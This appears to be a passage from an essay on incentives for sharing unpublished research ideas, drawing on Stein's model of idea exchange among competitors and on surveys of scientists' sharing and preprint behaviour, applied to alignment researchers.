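In a 2008 paper on conversations among competitors, the economist Jeremy Stein showed that people can have a selfish reason to share ideas even if they get no credit. His model has two rival producers who take turns to speak. The first has an idea that cuts the cost of making a product. If they explain it honestly, the second has a probability p of thinking of an improvement, which they can explain in return. The second can't think of the improvement without hearing the first idea. The conversation continues until one of them runs out of ideas or withholds one.

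In Stein's model, two producers compete for a fraction θ of their customers. Each has a probability p of improving on the last idea, and each new idea is worth β times as much as the one before, with β less than 1. A producer who keeps an idea back gains an advantage over the other, whose value depends on θ, but ends the flow of improvements. Stein showed that both will keep talking honestly if pβ is at least θ. For example, if p is 0.5 and β is 0.95, pβ is 0.475, so they will keep talking if they compete for 10% of their customers, but not if they compete for 60%.

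If either of two competitors could have the next idea without hearing the last one, they would stop sharing ideas honestly, even if they competed only weakly. Each would prefer to leave the other misinformed, since they would lose no future ideas by doing so.

Stein then extended the model to a line of people, so that after talking to the first person, the second could start a conversation with a third. The second person has to give away everything the first conversation produced in the hope of getting one more idea back. With the same numbers and a 10% overlap, they will do this only if they have six ideas or fewer. Rough ideas can therefore reach many people, while the most developed ones stay with the few who worked them out. The Balto commenter's habit of sharing ideas they didn't plan to finish fits this pattern.

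The two-person model fits two alignment researchers who regularly improve each other's drafts well. They compete for jobs and recognition rather than customers, and they may both want the problem solved, which would weaken the competition. In that case, they would probably keep talking even without acknowledgment. The model fits public posts poorly, because most readers never reply and the author may not be writing to get ideas back.

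It also suggests why newcomers get left out. An established researcher may not expect a stranger to make the next improvement, so has no selfish reason to start the conversation. Acknowledgement could help, because a reader with no idea to offer in return can still give credit.

### What scientists report

Haeussler and colleagues compared two models, their own and one about private requests, with a survey they ran in 2007 of biological scientists in Germany and the United Kingdom. They used answers from 1,173 academics, about a fifth of them in the UK. The survey distinguished sharing privately at another researcher's request from presenting unpublished results in public.

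Scientists who thought their field was more competitive were less willing both to answer private requests and to present unpublished work. Professors were more willing than untenured researchers to answer private requests, perhaps because they expect to be around when the favour can be returned, but tenure made no clear difference to public sharing. Members of larger teams were also more willing to answer requests but less willing to present unpublished work, perhaps because they could get feedback from nearby colleagues. People who believed that open exchange was normal in their field shared more in both ways.

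Haeussler and colleagues came close to testing whether stronger credit helps when they asked survey respondents whether someone who exploits other people's ideas against their will is bound to lose reputation. If fear of uncredited borrowing were a major reason for secrecy, respondents who expected borrowers to suffer should have been more willing to share. The survey found no such effect. The researchers suggest that people may underrate punishment where it works well because they rarely see a case. That is possible, but the result is still some evidence against expecting much from tougher enforcement.

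The survey has other limits. The response rate was only 13% among publishing researchers and 20% among inventors, although early and late respondents gave similar answers about sharing. The survey recorded attitudes at one time, so it can't show that competition caused the secrecy. The link between competition and public sharing also fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers dropped two of their four questions.

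Haeussler's 2010 paper, which probably uses much of the same data, covers 1,353 academic and 341 industry scientists. Both groups were less willing to share information that gave them a competitive advantage, and more willing if they thought their community followed the norms of open science. Industry scientists were also more likely to share when they expected something in return. Among academics, expecting something in return changed how much the information's competitive value discouraged them from sharing it.

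Jerry Thursby and colleagues later surveyed more than 7,000 researchers in nine disciplines. According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, over two thirds had released results from at least one study before formal publication, most often to get feedback. Those who shared least were the most worried that someone would beat them to publication. But only about 40% of computer scientists had shared results early, and only about 6% of all the researchers disclosed ideas at the concept stage, before they were sure the results were valid. Most private alignment drafts are at that stage, so we can infer little about them from the overall figure.

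Biologists who post preprints (papers shared publicly before peer review) rarely report losing out. In a 2019 survey by the preprint server bioRxiv, 0.7% of respondents said that posting one had kept them from publishing in the journal they wanted, according to *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers*. Counting lost priority as well brings the figure to about 2%, according to *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints in the life sciences*. Some people may not know that they lost anything, and those most afraid of losing out may never have posted a preprint. A preprint has a public date, which a private draft lacks, so researchers worried about credit may be safer posting a rough note publicly than showing it to a few people.

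None of these surveys studied alignment researchers separately, and they differ from biologists in ways that could matter. Their ideas are often easier to take, because a listener can use a concept without a cell line or a laboratory. Many of them also want other people to use their ideas, and many work outside universities, so tenure can't protect them. The findings on competition and open norms probably apply best to alignment researchers, since they appeared in both academia and industry. The effect of team size is less likely to apply, because an independent alignment researcher may have no team.

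On this evidence, more specific acknowledgements would probably encourage some sharing, mainly by people without secure positions, while larger rewards for being first could easily reduce it. A forum could test the effect of acknowledgements with little effort by asking a random half of its authors, just before they publish, to name anyone who supplied an idea and say what the idea was. After a year, it could check whether the people they named had commented on more drafts, and shared more of their own drafts, than people who helped the other authors.
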